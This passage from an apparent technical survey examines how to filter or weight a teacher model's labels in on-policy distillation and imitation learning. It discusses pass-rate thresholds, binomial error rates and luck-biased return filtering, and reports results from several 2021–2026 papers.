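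4. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities for the text it wrote in those attempts. Search results and other outside text do not count.

A teacher's overall score was a poor guide to its usefulness. In one analysis of 2,000 validation questions, the student scored 56.0%. The highest-scoring teacher scored 54.9% and could answer 57 of the questions that the student still got wrong. Another teacher scored 52.75% but could answer 78 of them.

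On seven question-answering benchmarks, the average scores of three student models rose from 35.6% to 38.4%, from 38.8% to 46.2% and from 47.8% to 50.4%. Most of the improvement depended on the filters. On one of the benchmarks, Natural Questions, the smallest student's score rose from 42.1% to 45.4% with the filters but only to 42.7% without them. That comparison removed all the filters at once, so it does not separate the effect of comparing success rates from that of dropping the student's correct attempts.

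The student also lost some skills while it recovered others. In the analysis of 2,000 questions, it gained 60 correct answers and lost 45, and Bian and colleagues had used those same questions to choose the best version of the student. The method also takes a lot of computation. If a tenth of the student's attempts pass the filters, each one kept requires about ten student attempts and ten teacher attempts.

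### How often is the teacher ahead?

*Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measured how many problems a relative test would keep. An 8-billion-parameter teacher and two smaller students each attempted 7,496 mathematics problems eight times.

| Result | Student with 0.6 billion parameters | Student with 1.7 billion parameters |
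|---|---|---|
| Teacher ahead, student never right | 23.2% | 7.4% |
| Teacher ahead, student sometimes right | 53.9% | 36.1% |
| Equal | 19.3% | 48.8% |
| Student ahead | 3.6% | 7.7% |

The test would reject 23% of the problems for the smaller student and 56% for the larger, mostly because the two models did equally well or both failed.

Chen and colleagues' method skips those problems. Where the student never succeeded, it uses the forward divergence to teach tokens that the student rarely writes. Where the student sometimes succeeded, it uses the reverse divergence to discourage particular mistakes. In both cases, it trains only on selected tokens. The method had the best average scores in the main comparison, but the researchers found that the gains came from the choice of loss and tokens, not from skipping problems. A relative test on whole problems may therefore help little by itself.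 The researchers sorted the problems only once, before training, so the categories did not change as the student improved.

A relative test estimates two success rates, and an error in either can make its result wrong. If teacher and student both have a 50% chance of solving a problem and make eight attempts each, the teacher succeeds more often than the student 40% of the time. Accepting an equal teacher may do little harm. But if the student's chance is 60%, the teacher still succeeds more often 25% of the time, and the test then accepts a worse teacher, which it is supposed to prevent.

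Direct evidence of that harm is limited. In one experiment, *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* had a teacher replace some of the student's tokens while the student was writing. This raised accuracy from 6.5% to as much as 66.6% on problems that only the teacher could solve alone, but lowered it from 31.2% to 18.8% on problems that only the student could solve alone. However, the drop amounts to just two correct answers in 16 attempts.

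### Should the student learn only from its failures?

Agentic-OPD drops the student's correct attempts because they need no correction. For the same reason, *DiffGate* (2026) uses the teacher's labels only on answers the verifier marked wrong. It also found that, in mathematics, teacher and student disagreed about as much on correct answers as on incorrect ones, so the amount of disagreement can't replace a verifier.

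Training on failures can also make a student worse. *Correcting or Continuing?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restricted distillation to mathematics problems that the student currently failed. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations, even though the student's probabilities kept moving closer to the teacher's. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight results in the same direction would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Yang and colleagues conclude that distillation works when the student's text is mostly correct before the teacher's label, and can otherwise reinforce mistakes.

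These results may be compatible because failing a problem sometimes is different from failing it every time. When a student solves a problem half the time, a failed attempt may be sound except for one slip, which the teacher can correct. If the student never solves the problem, its whole approach may be wrong, and the teacher's next-token probabilities may favor continuing it. This conjecture suggests that a filter should consider how often the student fails a problem as well as whether a particular attempt failed.

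### Judging the teacher token by token

A teacher that can solve a problem may still give bad labels at particular points in the student's text. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, measure whether the tokens a teacher prefers would help the student reach a correct answer. Let q(a) be the chance of a correct answer if the next token is a and the student writes the rest. The *teacher advantage* at that point is

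Σₐ p_teacher(a) q(a) − Σₐ p_student(a) q(a)

Suppose two tokens lead to a correct answer 70% and 30% of the time. A student that chooses them equally often succeeds 50% of the time. If the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, following the teacher at this one point would raise the success rate to 62%, so the advantage is +0.12. If the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the advantage is −0.12. As with the original Q-filter, the calculation has the student complete the rest of the task, but it uses actual attempts instead of a critic's predictions.

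To estimate q(a), Armandpour and colleagues had the student write 200 answers to each question. They then returned to points where different answers might branch off, inserted a particular token, and let the student finish. They aimed for 100 attempts per important token and ignored tokens with fewer than 20. The estimated success rate has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points with 100 attempts and up to 11 with 20. Each question required roughly 45,000 to 200,000 of these extra answers, so the method is useful for studying teachers but too slow to use as a filter during training.

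Two small students were tested on reading comprehension and general-knowledge questions. The eight teachers were three larger models and five versions of the student with example solutions in their prompts. The table gives the average teacher advantage.

| Student and task | Student's correct answers | Student's incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, reading | 0.002 | 0.008 |
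| 1.7 billion parameters, reading | −0.002 | 0.011 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, general knowledge | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, general knowledge | 0.001 | 0.010 |

On average, following the teacher at one point would raise the chance of success by about one percentage point or less on incorrect answers and make almost no difference on correct ones. The effect varied widely between points. Distillation would shift the student's probabilities in favour of success at only about 52% of the points, and helpful and harmful labels often alternated from one token to the next.

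A filter that removed every harmful label would keep about half the tokens and increase the average useful signal 10 to 15 times, by the researchers' measure. This is an upper limit, and some of the increase is automatic because the same noisy estimates determine which tokens to keep and how useful they are. The researchers did not train students on the selected tokens. They also looked for clues that are easier to compute and found that labels were slightly more helpful where teacher and student disagreed more, but the correlation was below 0.05.

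Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *When to Follow the Teacher*, estimate a similar advantage during training without any extra answers. Their method compares the mark for each student answer with the average mark of the others in its group. If the answer did better, training strengthens its tokens, especially those the teacher also favours, and weakens the alternatives the teacher would have preferred; if it did worse, training does the opposite. A single answer can't show which token made the difference, but over many answers, helpful tokens appear more often in the successful ones. The estimate is correct on average, provided the student has some chance of writing any token the teacher might choose. Because the estimate is noisy, Sabbaghi and colleagues cap the weight any one token can receive, and show that the capped version still favours tokens that help the student.

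With a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher, the method beat the best alternative by 2.4 points on one mathematics benchmark and 3.3 on another. In the larger comparison, however, ordinary distillation with the forward divergence did better on a benchmark that covers seven programming languages.

### Voting among several teachers

If no verifier can judge individual tokens, agreement among teachers may help. *Every Token Needs Its Own Teacher* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses seven teachers, all copies of the student. Each has the final answer and a different part of a reference solution in its prompt, such as the first half, the last three quarters or the whole text.

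Several teachers vote on each token the student writes. A teacher votes for the token if it gives that token a higher probability than the student did, and against it otherwise. Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the teachers give it 0.7, 0.6, 0.55, 0.5, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.2. The vote is five to two in favor, so the system ignores the two teachers who voted against. From the majority, it picks the teacher whose probabilities differ most from the student's, and the student learns only from that teacher at that token.

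To test the idea, Luo and colleagues had a teacher take over partway through a student's answer, write 64 to 256 tokens, and hand the answer back. The most helpful teacher belonged to the majority in 78–91% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the majority always contains at least four of the seven teachers and often more, so a teacher chosen at random would usually belong to it too. In one setting, teachers in the majority raised accuracy by 3.34 points on average, and those in the minority by 1.88. These figures are hard to reconcile with the reported average of 2.34 for all teachers, which should be closer to the majority's figure.

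The training results are more informative. These are the average scores of a student with 1.7 billion parameters on three mathematics benchmarks:

| How the system chose a teacher for each token | Score |
|---|---|
| No distillation | 51.1 |
| At random from all seven | 53.6 |
| Most different from the student, no vote | 52.9 |
| At random from the majority | 56.6 |
| Most different from the student, within the majority | 57.0 |
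| Always the first three quarters of the solution | 56.2 |

Voting added 3.0 points when the system otherwise chose a teacher at random and 4.1 when it chose the most different teacher. But the full method was only 0.8 points better than the best single teacher. The researchers tested each student every 50 steps and reported its best result on the test problems. This makes all the scores somewhat too high and small differences hard to interpret.

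These seven teachers have the same weights, so they probably share many mistakes, which a vote can't remove. The reference solutions reduce this risk, but many tasks don't have such outside evidence.

### When the student outgrows the teacher

The teacher's chance of passing TGOPD's test stays the same throughout training, even if the student becomes better than the teacher. *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how a fixed teacher's labels lose value as its student improves.

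OCR (optical character recognition) turns the image of a page into text. Language models doing OCR tend to correct spelling mistakes, even when the task is to copy the page exactly. The researchers made 1,000 test pages with 3,564 deliberately altered words. The student saw the image, while the teacher received the correct transcription as text and was told to change only the formatting of the headings. The teacher started from the same base model as the student and was then trained on 200,000 copying examples.

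For this measurement, the student trained with GRPO alone. At several stages, the researchers compared the teacher's and student's probabilities for the tokens in the altered words. They counted a label as helpful if the teacher's probability was more than 0.1 above the student's for a correct token or more than 0.1 below it for an incorrect one. They counted the reverse as harmful.

| Training step | Altered words copied correctly | Helpful labels | Harmful labels | Helpful labels per harmful label |
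|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.18% | 3,732 | 297 | 12.57 |
| 100 | 94.16% | 2,270 | 3,443 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 97.78% | 1,261 | 8,908 | 0.14 |
| 300 | 98.06% | 1,175 | 10,273 | 0.11 |

At the last stage, the teacher still lowered the probability of every incorrect token, so it had not become worse at spotting mistakes. But only 25 incorrect tokens remained, down from 3,252 at the start. Every harmful label at that stage was on a token the student already had right. For example, one page spelled "worsen" as "wcrsen". The student copied it correctly, but the teacher gave one of the tokens a probability of about 0.00001, even though the altered spelling was in its prompt.

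The count of harmful labels somewhat overstates the problem. The student learned to split altered words into more tokens, from an average of 1.2 per word to 3.8, so each word could produce more harmful labels. A teacher that ranks a different split higher is also not necessarily wrong. At step 300, the teacher's top token was consistent with the printed text in 43% of the harmful cases and conflicted with it in 56%. Still, the conflicts were real and became more common. The share of the student's correct tokens for which the teacher ranked a wrong token higher rose from 9.5% at step 100 to 42.9% at step 300.

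Wang and colleagues used these findings to design a method called GAD-RL, which reduces the teacher's influence page by page. The student writes eight transcriptions of each page, and each receives a score between 0 and 1 for its accuracy. If any of them scores at least 0.95, the teacher's labels have no effect on that page. Otherwise, their weight depends on the average score, R:

weight = (e^(−3R) − e^(−3)) / (1 − e^(−3))

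The weight is 1 when the average score is 0, about 0.18 when it is 0.5, and 0.018 when it is 0.9. GRPO continues on every page, whatever the weight. The method also gives less weight to a token if the student assigns a very low probability to the teacher's most likely alternative, which prevents sudden large changes.

The table shows the percentage of altered words that two students copied correctly on a separate benchmark, CHAOS-Bench.

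| Training method | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 51.47 | 52.55 |
| GRPO with teacher's labels at a constant weight | 55.49 | 41.67 |
| GAD-RL | 59.92 | 56.37 |

At a constant weight, the same kind of teacher improved one student's score and lowered the other's by almost 11 points. GAD-RL improved both. With the first student, the researchers also tried steadily reducing the teacher's weight, which gave 56.93%, and using its labels only on low-scoring transcriptions, which gave 57.75%. Both worked better than a constant weight but worse than adjusting the weight to the student's results on each page.

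The gradual reduction mattered much more than the cut-off at 0.95. The first student's score fell to 54.14% without the reduction but only to 59.31% without the cut-off, since the labels already had very little weight on pages with high scores. Neither rule tests the teacher. Both rely on its labels being useful wherever the student is doing badly, which was reasonable for a teacher that had the correct transcription in its prompt. A teacher without the transcription could be wrong on those pages, where GAD-RL would give its labels the most weight.

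## How strict should the threshold be?

A filter can mistakenly accept a bad teacher, whose labels train the student towards wrong actions, or reject a good one and deprive the student of its labels. With a fixed amount of testing, a stricter threshold makes the first error rarer and the second more common.

How much harm each error does depends on the system. When TGOPD wrongly rejects a teacher, the student can usually still learn from the verifier's marks on its own answers. A robot that rejects a good demonstration may waste several minutes of an operator's work. If there are few demonstrations, the robot may have nothing else to learn from in the situation the rejected one covered.

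### How often does a small test give the wrong answer?

If a teacher's true pass rate is R, it passes at least k of n independent attempts with probability

Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) Rʲ (1 − R)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j attempts out of n. Under TGOPD's two-of-three rule, this gives 0.216 for a teacher with a true rate of 0.3, 0.5 for one at 0.5, and 0.896 for one at 0.8. The rule therefore admits the weak teacher about one time in five and turns away the strong one about one time in ten.

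Requiring three passes out of five is better on both counts. The weak teacher meets that threshold with probability 0.163 and the strong one with probability 0.942. For five out of nine, the probabilities are 0.099 and 0.980. Extra attempts reduce both errors but take time. Three attempts per prompt already took up most of the teacher's idle time in TGOPD, so nine would probably slow training.

With the number of attempts fixed at five, changing the threshold only exchanges one error for the other:

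| Passes required | True rate 0.3 | True rate 0.5 | True rate 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.832 | 0.969 | 1.000 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.472 | 0.813 | 0.993 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.163 | 0.500 | 0.942 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.031 | 0.188 | 0.737 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.002 | 0.031 | 0.328 |

Suppose the teacher has a true success rate of 0.8 on 800 good prompts and 0.3 on 200 bad ones. Raising the requirement from two passes out of five to three rejects 62 more bad prompts and loses 41 good ones. Going from three to four rejects another 26 bad prompts and loses 164 good ones. Going from four to five rejects only 6 more and loses 328, so it is worthwhile only if a bad prompt does almost 60 times as much harm as a good prompt does good. With 800 bad prompts and 200 good ones, going from three to four would reject 106 bad prompts and lose 41 good ones, which is a much better trade-off. A stricter threshold therefore makes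 more sense when the teacher is usually wrong.

*Verify Before You Distill* points out that a threshold's meaning depends on the number of attempts. Three attempts can only produce pass rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 both require at least two passes. A threshold of 0.7 requires all three attempts to pass, which happens only 51% of the time for the strong teacher.

### TGOPD's threshold sweep

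TGOPD tested all five thresholds with five attempts per prompt. At each threshold, the 4-billion-parameter student trained on mathematics for 99 steps and then took three competition benchmarks: AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and HMMT, a university-run tournament. All three scores peaked at three passes out of five. The table shows this result alongside the main experiment, which required two passes out of three.

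| Benchmark | No gate | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 61.1 | 64.8 | 64.4 |
| AIME 2026 | 71.2 | 73.5 | 73.1 |
| HMMT | 54.3 | 55.7 | 58.0 |

Lower thresholds still beat having no gate on AIME 2025 and HMMT, but by less. When the gate required five passes out of five, the HMMT score dropped to 52.0, 2.3 points below the student trained without a gate. The researchers think the strict gate threw out useful labels. This is consistent with the binomial table, which shows that the gate would reject a teacher with a true pass rate of 0.8 two times in three.

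The comparison with the ungated student is less reliable than the comparison between thresholds. The ungated scores come from the main experiments, which used the same starting student, data and optimisation settings. But the sweep ran for 99 steps, and the paper doesn't report the length of the ungated run, so part of the difference may come from unequal training.

Chance may also explain some of the pattern. The two-of-three and three-of-five rules admit nearly the same teachers, yet their HMMT scores differ by 2.3 points, the same as the shortfall at five out of five. One student produced all three benchmark scores at each setting, so a lucky training run would raise them together. This makes a shared peak more likely than the one-in-25 chance we would expect if the threshold made no difference and the benchmarks were independent.

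The short training could also have put strict gates at a disadvantage. When the gate is closed, the student trains on the prompt with GRPO, which is usually slower than distillation. A student that spends most of its 99 steps on GRPO may not have had time to catch up, so the best threshold might be higher in a longer run. The sweep is reasonable evidence against the two extremes, but it can't show whether a threshold of 60% is better or worse than one of 67%.

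### When strictness costs too much data

A common alternative to a fixed pass mark is to rank the recorded runs by return and copy only the best few per cent. *Decision Transformer* (2021), which introduced a model that chooses actions to match a requested return, tested this method for comparison. In the table, a score of 100 matches an expert on the movement tasks and a human gamer on the two Atari games.

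| Share of data kept | Eight movement datasets, average | Breakout | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56.7 | 28.5 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 52.7 | 73.5 | 13.3 |
| 40% | 49.4 | 108.2 | 72.7 |
| 100% | 39.5 | 138.9 | 85.2 |

The strictest filter performed best on average in the movement tasks but by far the worst in the Atari games. The paper attributes this to the amount of data. The movement tasks had plenty, while the Atari students had only 1% of an agent's recorded play.

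The benefit of a strict threshold also depended on variation in quality, because a filter can't help much if the runs it keeps are no better than the ones it drops. Four of the movement datasets recorded an agent while it was still learning, so they mixed poor early runs with better late ones. On those, keeping the top 10% raised the average score from 18.6 to 53.7. The other four came from a single half-trained policy, and there the same filter changed the average from 60.7 to 59.7.

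*Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) found similar results on real robot arms when it compared cloning all the data with cloning only the best trajectories. In the hardest task, picking up an object and placing it, the student scored 0.818 with all the data, 0.789 with either the top 90% or the top 70%, and 0.723 with the top half. The full dataset also gave the highest average in the three easier tasks. These differences are small compared with the scores' standard deviation, which was about 0.2 in the pick-and-place task, so the safest interpretation is that filtering did not help.

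*GRAM-R²* (2025), like TGOPD, found that a middle setting worked best, though its experiment did not involve distillation. It trained a model to judge answers using labels the model had produced itself, and keeping the 500,000 most confident labels per round worked better than keeping 300,000 or 700,000. The best threshold evidently depends on how much good data lies just below it, which is hard to know in advance. *Decision Transformer* notes that the only way to find the best share of the data to keep was to run the students on the task.

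### How many steps to remove before a failure

In MEGA-DAgger, strictness also depends on how many steps the filter deletes when the safety score turns negative. It has to delete enough steps to remove the mistake that caused the danger, but not so many that it also removes good driving.

Sun and colleagues chose the number of steps by experiment. They trained ten preliminary students with HG-DAgger and the safety filter, using values from 0 to 100. Seventy steps gave the highest overtaking rate and the lowest collision rate.

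The paper later reports its success on those same measures, and choosing a setting this way favours lucky results. Each student in the paper's evaluations drove 100 test runs. If a student's true overtaking rate is 70%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Among ten equally good students, the best measured rate would be about 7 points too high on average.

The published results don't contain that error directly, because they come from students trained later. But the researchers fitted the filter to this race, and the improvement over HG-DAgger includes whatever that tuning added. Choosing the number of steps on one track and reporting the results on another would be a better check. Seventy steps also isn't a value to reuse on other tasks, where a mistake may take longer to show.

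### A high threshold can reward luck

As explained earlier, filtering by success can't make an exactly copied policy worse, but this assumes that success is the objective. If the objective is expected return, a threshold on the return can favour an action that is more likely to exceed the threshold over one with a higher expected return.

A threshold that is too strict can make the student worse than its teacher. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 2, while a gamble gives 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1. A teacher that chooses each half the time averages 1.5. In 1,000 runs, it plays safe 500 times and gambles 500 times, winning about 50. A threshold of 5 keeps only those 50 wins, so the student learns to gamble every time and averages 1. More data doesn't help, because safe runs always score below the threshold.

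A threshold of 1 keeps all 500 safe runs and the 50 wins. The student then gambles one time in eleven and earns about 1.91. In this example, the looser rule gives the better student.

Russo compares a threshold with a filter that has no such bias. Rescale the returns to lie between 0 and 1, and keep each run with a probability equal to its return. Here that means keeping a fifth of the safe runs and all the wins, or 100 safe runs and 50 gambles. The student plays safe two thirds of the time and earns 1.67. The gain from using a threshold instead is

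gain(threshold) / gain(unbiased filter) = (v_threshold / v_unbiased) × correlation

Here v is the standard deviation of the actions' chances of being kept, divided by the mean chance. The correlation is between an action's chance of passing the threshold and its true value.

With a threshold of 5, the actions pass with probabilities 0 and 0.1, so v is 1, three times the unbiased filter's 1/3. But the worse action passes more often, so the correlation is −1 and the filter causes a loss of 0.5, three times the size of the unbiased filter's gain of 0.17. With a threshold of 1, the correlation is +1 and v is about 0.82, so the gain is almost two and a half times the unbiased filter's.

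A threshold can therefore be much better than the unbiased filter or much worse. In a larger example, Russo considers 99 actions with erratic rewards averaging 0.5 and one action that reliably yields about 0.9. As the threshold rises, the student at first improves far more than with the unbiased filter. At very high thresholds, it does worse than the policy it copied, because only the erratic actions ever yield rewards that high.

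Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, analysed students that learn to choose actions according to a requested return. They use nearly the same example, in which asking for the highest return makes the student reject a sure payoff slightly below it and take a gamble that almost always fails. Their general result limits how far the student can fall short of the request:

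requested return − actual return ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²

H is the number of steps, ε is the largest chance that an action doesn't have its usual result, and α is the share of recorded runs that reached the requested return. If the task is fully predictable, ε is zero and the student achieves the requested return. Otherwise, the possible shortfall grows as qualifying runs become rarer. The possible shortfall is about eight and a half times as large when one run in 100 qualifies as when one in ten does.

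The problem can arise even without an extreme request. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which a safe action always earns 1, and one of the gambles sometimes earns 1 but loses 2.5 on average. A third of the runs that earned exactly 1 were gambles. A student that copied those runs to earn 1 would lose 0.17 on average, even though the safe action guarantees 1.

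### Taking the luck out of the score

The simplest remedy is to try the same action several times and average the results, but this takes many trials when wins are rare. In the gambling example, the average of ten gambles equals or beats the safe action's payoff 26% of the time, compared with 0.2% for 100 gambles. Repeated trials are practical in a simulator, or with a language model that can answer the same prompt again, but a real robot can seldom return to exactly the same situation.

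If a system can't repeat a run, it can average over similar runs. Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, trains a neural network to sort runs into groups and penalizes it if a run's group helps to predict chance events. Each run then receives the average return of its group, so a winning gamble scores no better than a losing one of the same kind. The table compares the best results for students trained on single returns, students trained on group averages, and CQL, a method that estimates the value of each action. The highest possible average score is 1 in every task.

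| Task | Single returns | Group averages | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 2048, a number puzzle | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The researchers built these tasks to involve a lot of luck, unlike most standard benchmarks, so the differences would probably be smaller elsewhere. CQL's result in Connect Four also shows that estimating values does not solve the problem if the estimates are poor.

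A value function can also reduce the effect of luck on scores for real robots. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method that trains a value function on demonstrations, human corrections and the robot's own runs. RECAP scores an action by how much the robot's expected outcome improved over the next few steps, so luck near the end of a run doesn't raise the score of every earlier action.

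Luck within those few steps still affects the score, however. In the gambling example, the teacher's expected return before it chooses is 1.5, so the safe action scores +0.5, a lost gamble −1.5 and a won gamble +8.5. A filter that keeps positive scores still keeps the 50 wins, and one that keeps the top 5% keeps only those wins.

### Fixed, relative and rising thresholds

A fixed threshold suits a score with a natural meaning, such as success or failure. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) keeps only the successes when tasks either succeed or fail, and the top 10% when returns are graded. TGOPD's sweep is the most direct evidence on where to set a fixed threshold for a teacher, but it covers only one student in one subject.

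A percentile threshold adapts to the scale of the scores, but it always accepts the same share of labels, so it accepts some even when all are poor and rejects most even when all are good. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) and *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) both train robots with versions of RECAP that mark an action as good if its estimated advantage is in the top 30%. In *Meituan-Robotics-0*, the percentile is calculated over all the data collected so far, so the score needed to pass can rise as the robots improve.

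Both systems exempt the human teacher by marking every human correction as good, whatever its estimated advantage. This protects good corrections from a faulty value function, but it assumes that the corrections are good, which is what a performance filter is supposed to test. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections were often no better than the robot's own actions. *Meituan-Robotics-0* does apply some outcome filtering when it trains students with HG-DAgger, keeping only corrections from successful episodes.

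A threshold can also be relative to the student's performance, as in the Q-filter and Agentic-OPD. This avoids choosing a fixed pass mark, but it requires estimates of both the teacher's and the student's performance. Agentic-OPD's results also do not separate the effect of this comparison from the effects of its other filters.

A system can also raise the threshold over time. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) describes ReST, an earlier method in which a language model trains repeatedly on its own answers, requiring a higher score each time. The paper notes that raising the threshold has no effect if answers are scored only as right or wrong, because every threshold between 0 and 1 then selects the same answers. A teacher's pass rate over several attempts can take intermediate values, so a system could start by requiring two passes out of five and later require four.

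The closest evidence on such a timetable comes from the text-copying experiments by Wang and colleagues. Steadily reducing the weight of the teacher's labels helped, but adjusting the weight to the student's results helped more.

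## What is lost when rejected labels are thrown away?

DAgger collects labels in situations that the student reaches through its own mistakes, because recorded demonstrations seldom include such situations. They are often hard for the teacher too, so a filter based on the teacher's performance will reject the most labels where the student has the fewest. This can leave the student without labels for the situations DAgger is meant to cover.

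### Easy situations and hard ones

Suppose a student visits 1,000 different situations in one round, 800 of them easy and 200 hard. The teacher gives the right label 95% of the time in an easy situation and 40% of the time in a hard one. Before the filter admits a label, the teacher makes three separate attempts in the same situation.

| | Easy | Hard | Hard situations' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations visited | 800 | 200 | 20% |
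| Labels admitted, two of three attempts must succeed | 794 | 70 | 8% |
| Labels admitted, all three must succeed | 686 | 13 | 2% |

If 5% of the situations in the teacher's own demonstrations were hard, the stricter filter would leave the student with a smaller share of hard situations than plain cloning would.

The filter may not improve the labels it keeps. If the teacher has the same 40% chance of being right in every hard situation, three extra attempts don't show whether a particular label is right, and the 70 labels that pass are still right only 40% of the time. If the teacher is always right in 80 of the hard situations and always wrong in the other 120, the filter keeps exactly the 80 good labels, but the student has no labels for the other 120 situations.

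The harm from discarding a label depends on what the student does without it. If the student guesses at random among four possible actions, it is right 25% of the time, so copying a teacher who is right 40% of the time would have been an improvement. If the student can work out the right action half the time from similar easy situations, it is better off without that teacher's labels.

Filtering by performance can discard a larger share of runs on hard problems than on easier ones. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained language models to repair software and kept only runs whose final code passed the tests. On 2,308 problems that a language model had already solved, 62.3% of runs passed. On another 2,476 problems, which were much harder, 12% passed. With one run per problem, the harder set would make up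 52% of the runs attempted but only about 17% of those kept.

### A failed answer is weak evidence about the labels

In on-policy distillation, the usual test grades an answer the teacher wrote, but the labels are the teacher's token probabilities on an answer the student wrote. A teacher might set up a problem correctly, make an arithmetic mistake near the end and fail the test. Its token probabilities for the student's algebra could still be sound.

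Ai, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose Learnability-Weighted Distillation (LWD) in *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers*. LWD keeps the labels from failed problems but gives them less weight. The method is offline, so it collects the student's answers and the teacher's labels once and reuses them throughout training. This saves computation, but a bad label continues to affect training, as it does in DAgger's growing dataset.

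One way to judge the labels would be to have the teacher continue from many points in each student answer and count how often it reached a correct solution. That would take so much extra writing that it would cancel most of the savings from working offline. LWD uses a cheaper signal:

1. The student writes an answer to each problem, and the system stores the teacher's probabilities for its tokens.
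2. The teacher writes one answer of its own to each problem, and a verifier marks it.
3. A copy of the student trains only on the problems the teacher solved.
4. For each problem the teacher failed, the system measures how this training changed the probability of the student's stored answer.
5. Each of these answers receives a weight based on that change. Problems the teacher solved keep a weight of 1.
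6. The original student then trains on the whole collection with those weights.

The signal for one token is

ℓ = log p_after(token) − log p_before(token)

If training on the solved problems raises a token's probability from 0.30 to 0.36, ℓ is about +0.18. If it lowers the probability to 0.24, ℓ is about −0.22. The system smooths these values over 33 tokens, then calculates their average and variation across the answer. Answers with a low average or unusually large variation get a weight of 0.15, those with a high average and steadier values get 0.35, and the rest get 0.25.

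For the 4-billion-parameter student in mathematics, even the top group had a negative average, −0.073, compared with −0.137 for the bottom group. Training on the solved problems made a typical token about 7% less likely in the top group and about 13% less likely in the bottom one.

The signal measures whether the student's text looks like the kind of work that successful problems encourage, but doesn't check whether any label is right. In the examples Ai and colleagues examined, answers in the top group sometimes contained complete solutions to problems the teacher had failed, while those in the bottom group stalled or kept starting again. Because a low value can also mark a token where the student went wrong and most needs correcting, the researchers give the whole answer one weight instead of reducing the weight of individual tokens.

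### How much do the weights help?

Ai and colleagues used the 4-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher, which failed 4,830 of the 17,398 training problems (28%). They compared four ways of treating the failed problems. The scores are percentages of correct answers on three mathematics competitions.

| Weight of failed problems | Average | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
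| Full | 55.0 | 66.4 | 58.0 | 40.5 |
| Zero | 55.5 | 67.1 | 59.6 | 39.7 |
| Shared weight of 0.25 | 56.4 | 68.7 | 59.3 | 41.1 |
| Individual weights | 57.1 | 69.1 | 60.0 | 42.1 |

These differences are small. Each competition has 30 problems, so solving one more problem every time would add 1.1 points to the average. The gap between full and zero weight is less than half of that, and the gap between shared and individual weights is about two thirds of it. As with TGOPD, the paper reports only one trained student for each setting.

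The evidence is stronger for reducing the weight than for setting it individually. Shared weights of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.50 gave averages of 56.6, 56.4 and 56.3, all above both extremes. Individual weights scored only 0.5 points higher than the best shared weight, and a version with different boundaries between the groups scored 56.4, no better than a shared weight. The individual weights average 0.24 on these problems, so the failed cases had almost the same total influence as with a shared weight of 0.25. Any real advantage must therefore come from how LWD divides that influence among the answers.

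Individual weights also take more compute, because they need an extra round of training that a shared weight does not. That round raised the total from 10.6 to 22.0 GPU hours.

LWD beat full weighting in all ten comparisons across two student sizes and five benchmarks, so reducing the weight probably helps. But the programming results make the reason less clear. The training problems had no tests, so a teacher counted as successful if it finished normally and produced a single valid Python program, whether or not the program worked. The larger student still gained 1.8 and 1.7 points on the two programming benchmarks, so those gains did not require knowing which of the teacher's programs were correct.

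### Skipping a prompt or learning from reward

*Verify Before You Distill* tested what to do with a prompt after TGOPD's gate rejects the teacher's labels for it. One version skipped the rejected prompts, and the standard version used GRPO, which trains the student on its own answers using the verifier's marks. The table gives average benchmark scores.

| Training | No gate | Skip rejected prompts | Learn from the verifier's marks |
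|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B student | 62.20 | 63.52 | 64.67 |
| Mathematics, 35B student | 71.60 | 71.67 | 72.27 |
| Three subjects, 4B student | 53.40 | 54.97 | 54.54 |
| Three subjects, 35B student | 60.99 | 61.78 | 61.94 |

Skipping the prompts worked at least as well as trusting the teacher in all four settings, although the difference was negligible for the larger student in mathematics. Losing coverage evidently did little harm on average, perhaps because the students already had some ability in every subject and did not need a label for every prompt.

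The value of the replacement is less consistent. In mathematics, it accounted for nearly half of the smaller student's gain and almost all of the larger student's. But when the smaller student trained on all three subjects, skipping was better by 0.43 points. Skipping was also better on all three mathematics benchmarks, whereas replacement had been better on them in the mathematics-only run. Mixing the subjects may have changed the effect of the reward, but the runs were not repeated, so chance could also explain a reversal of this size.

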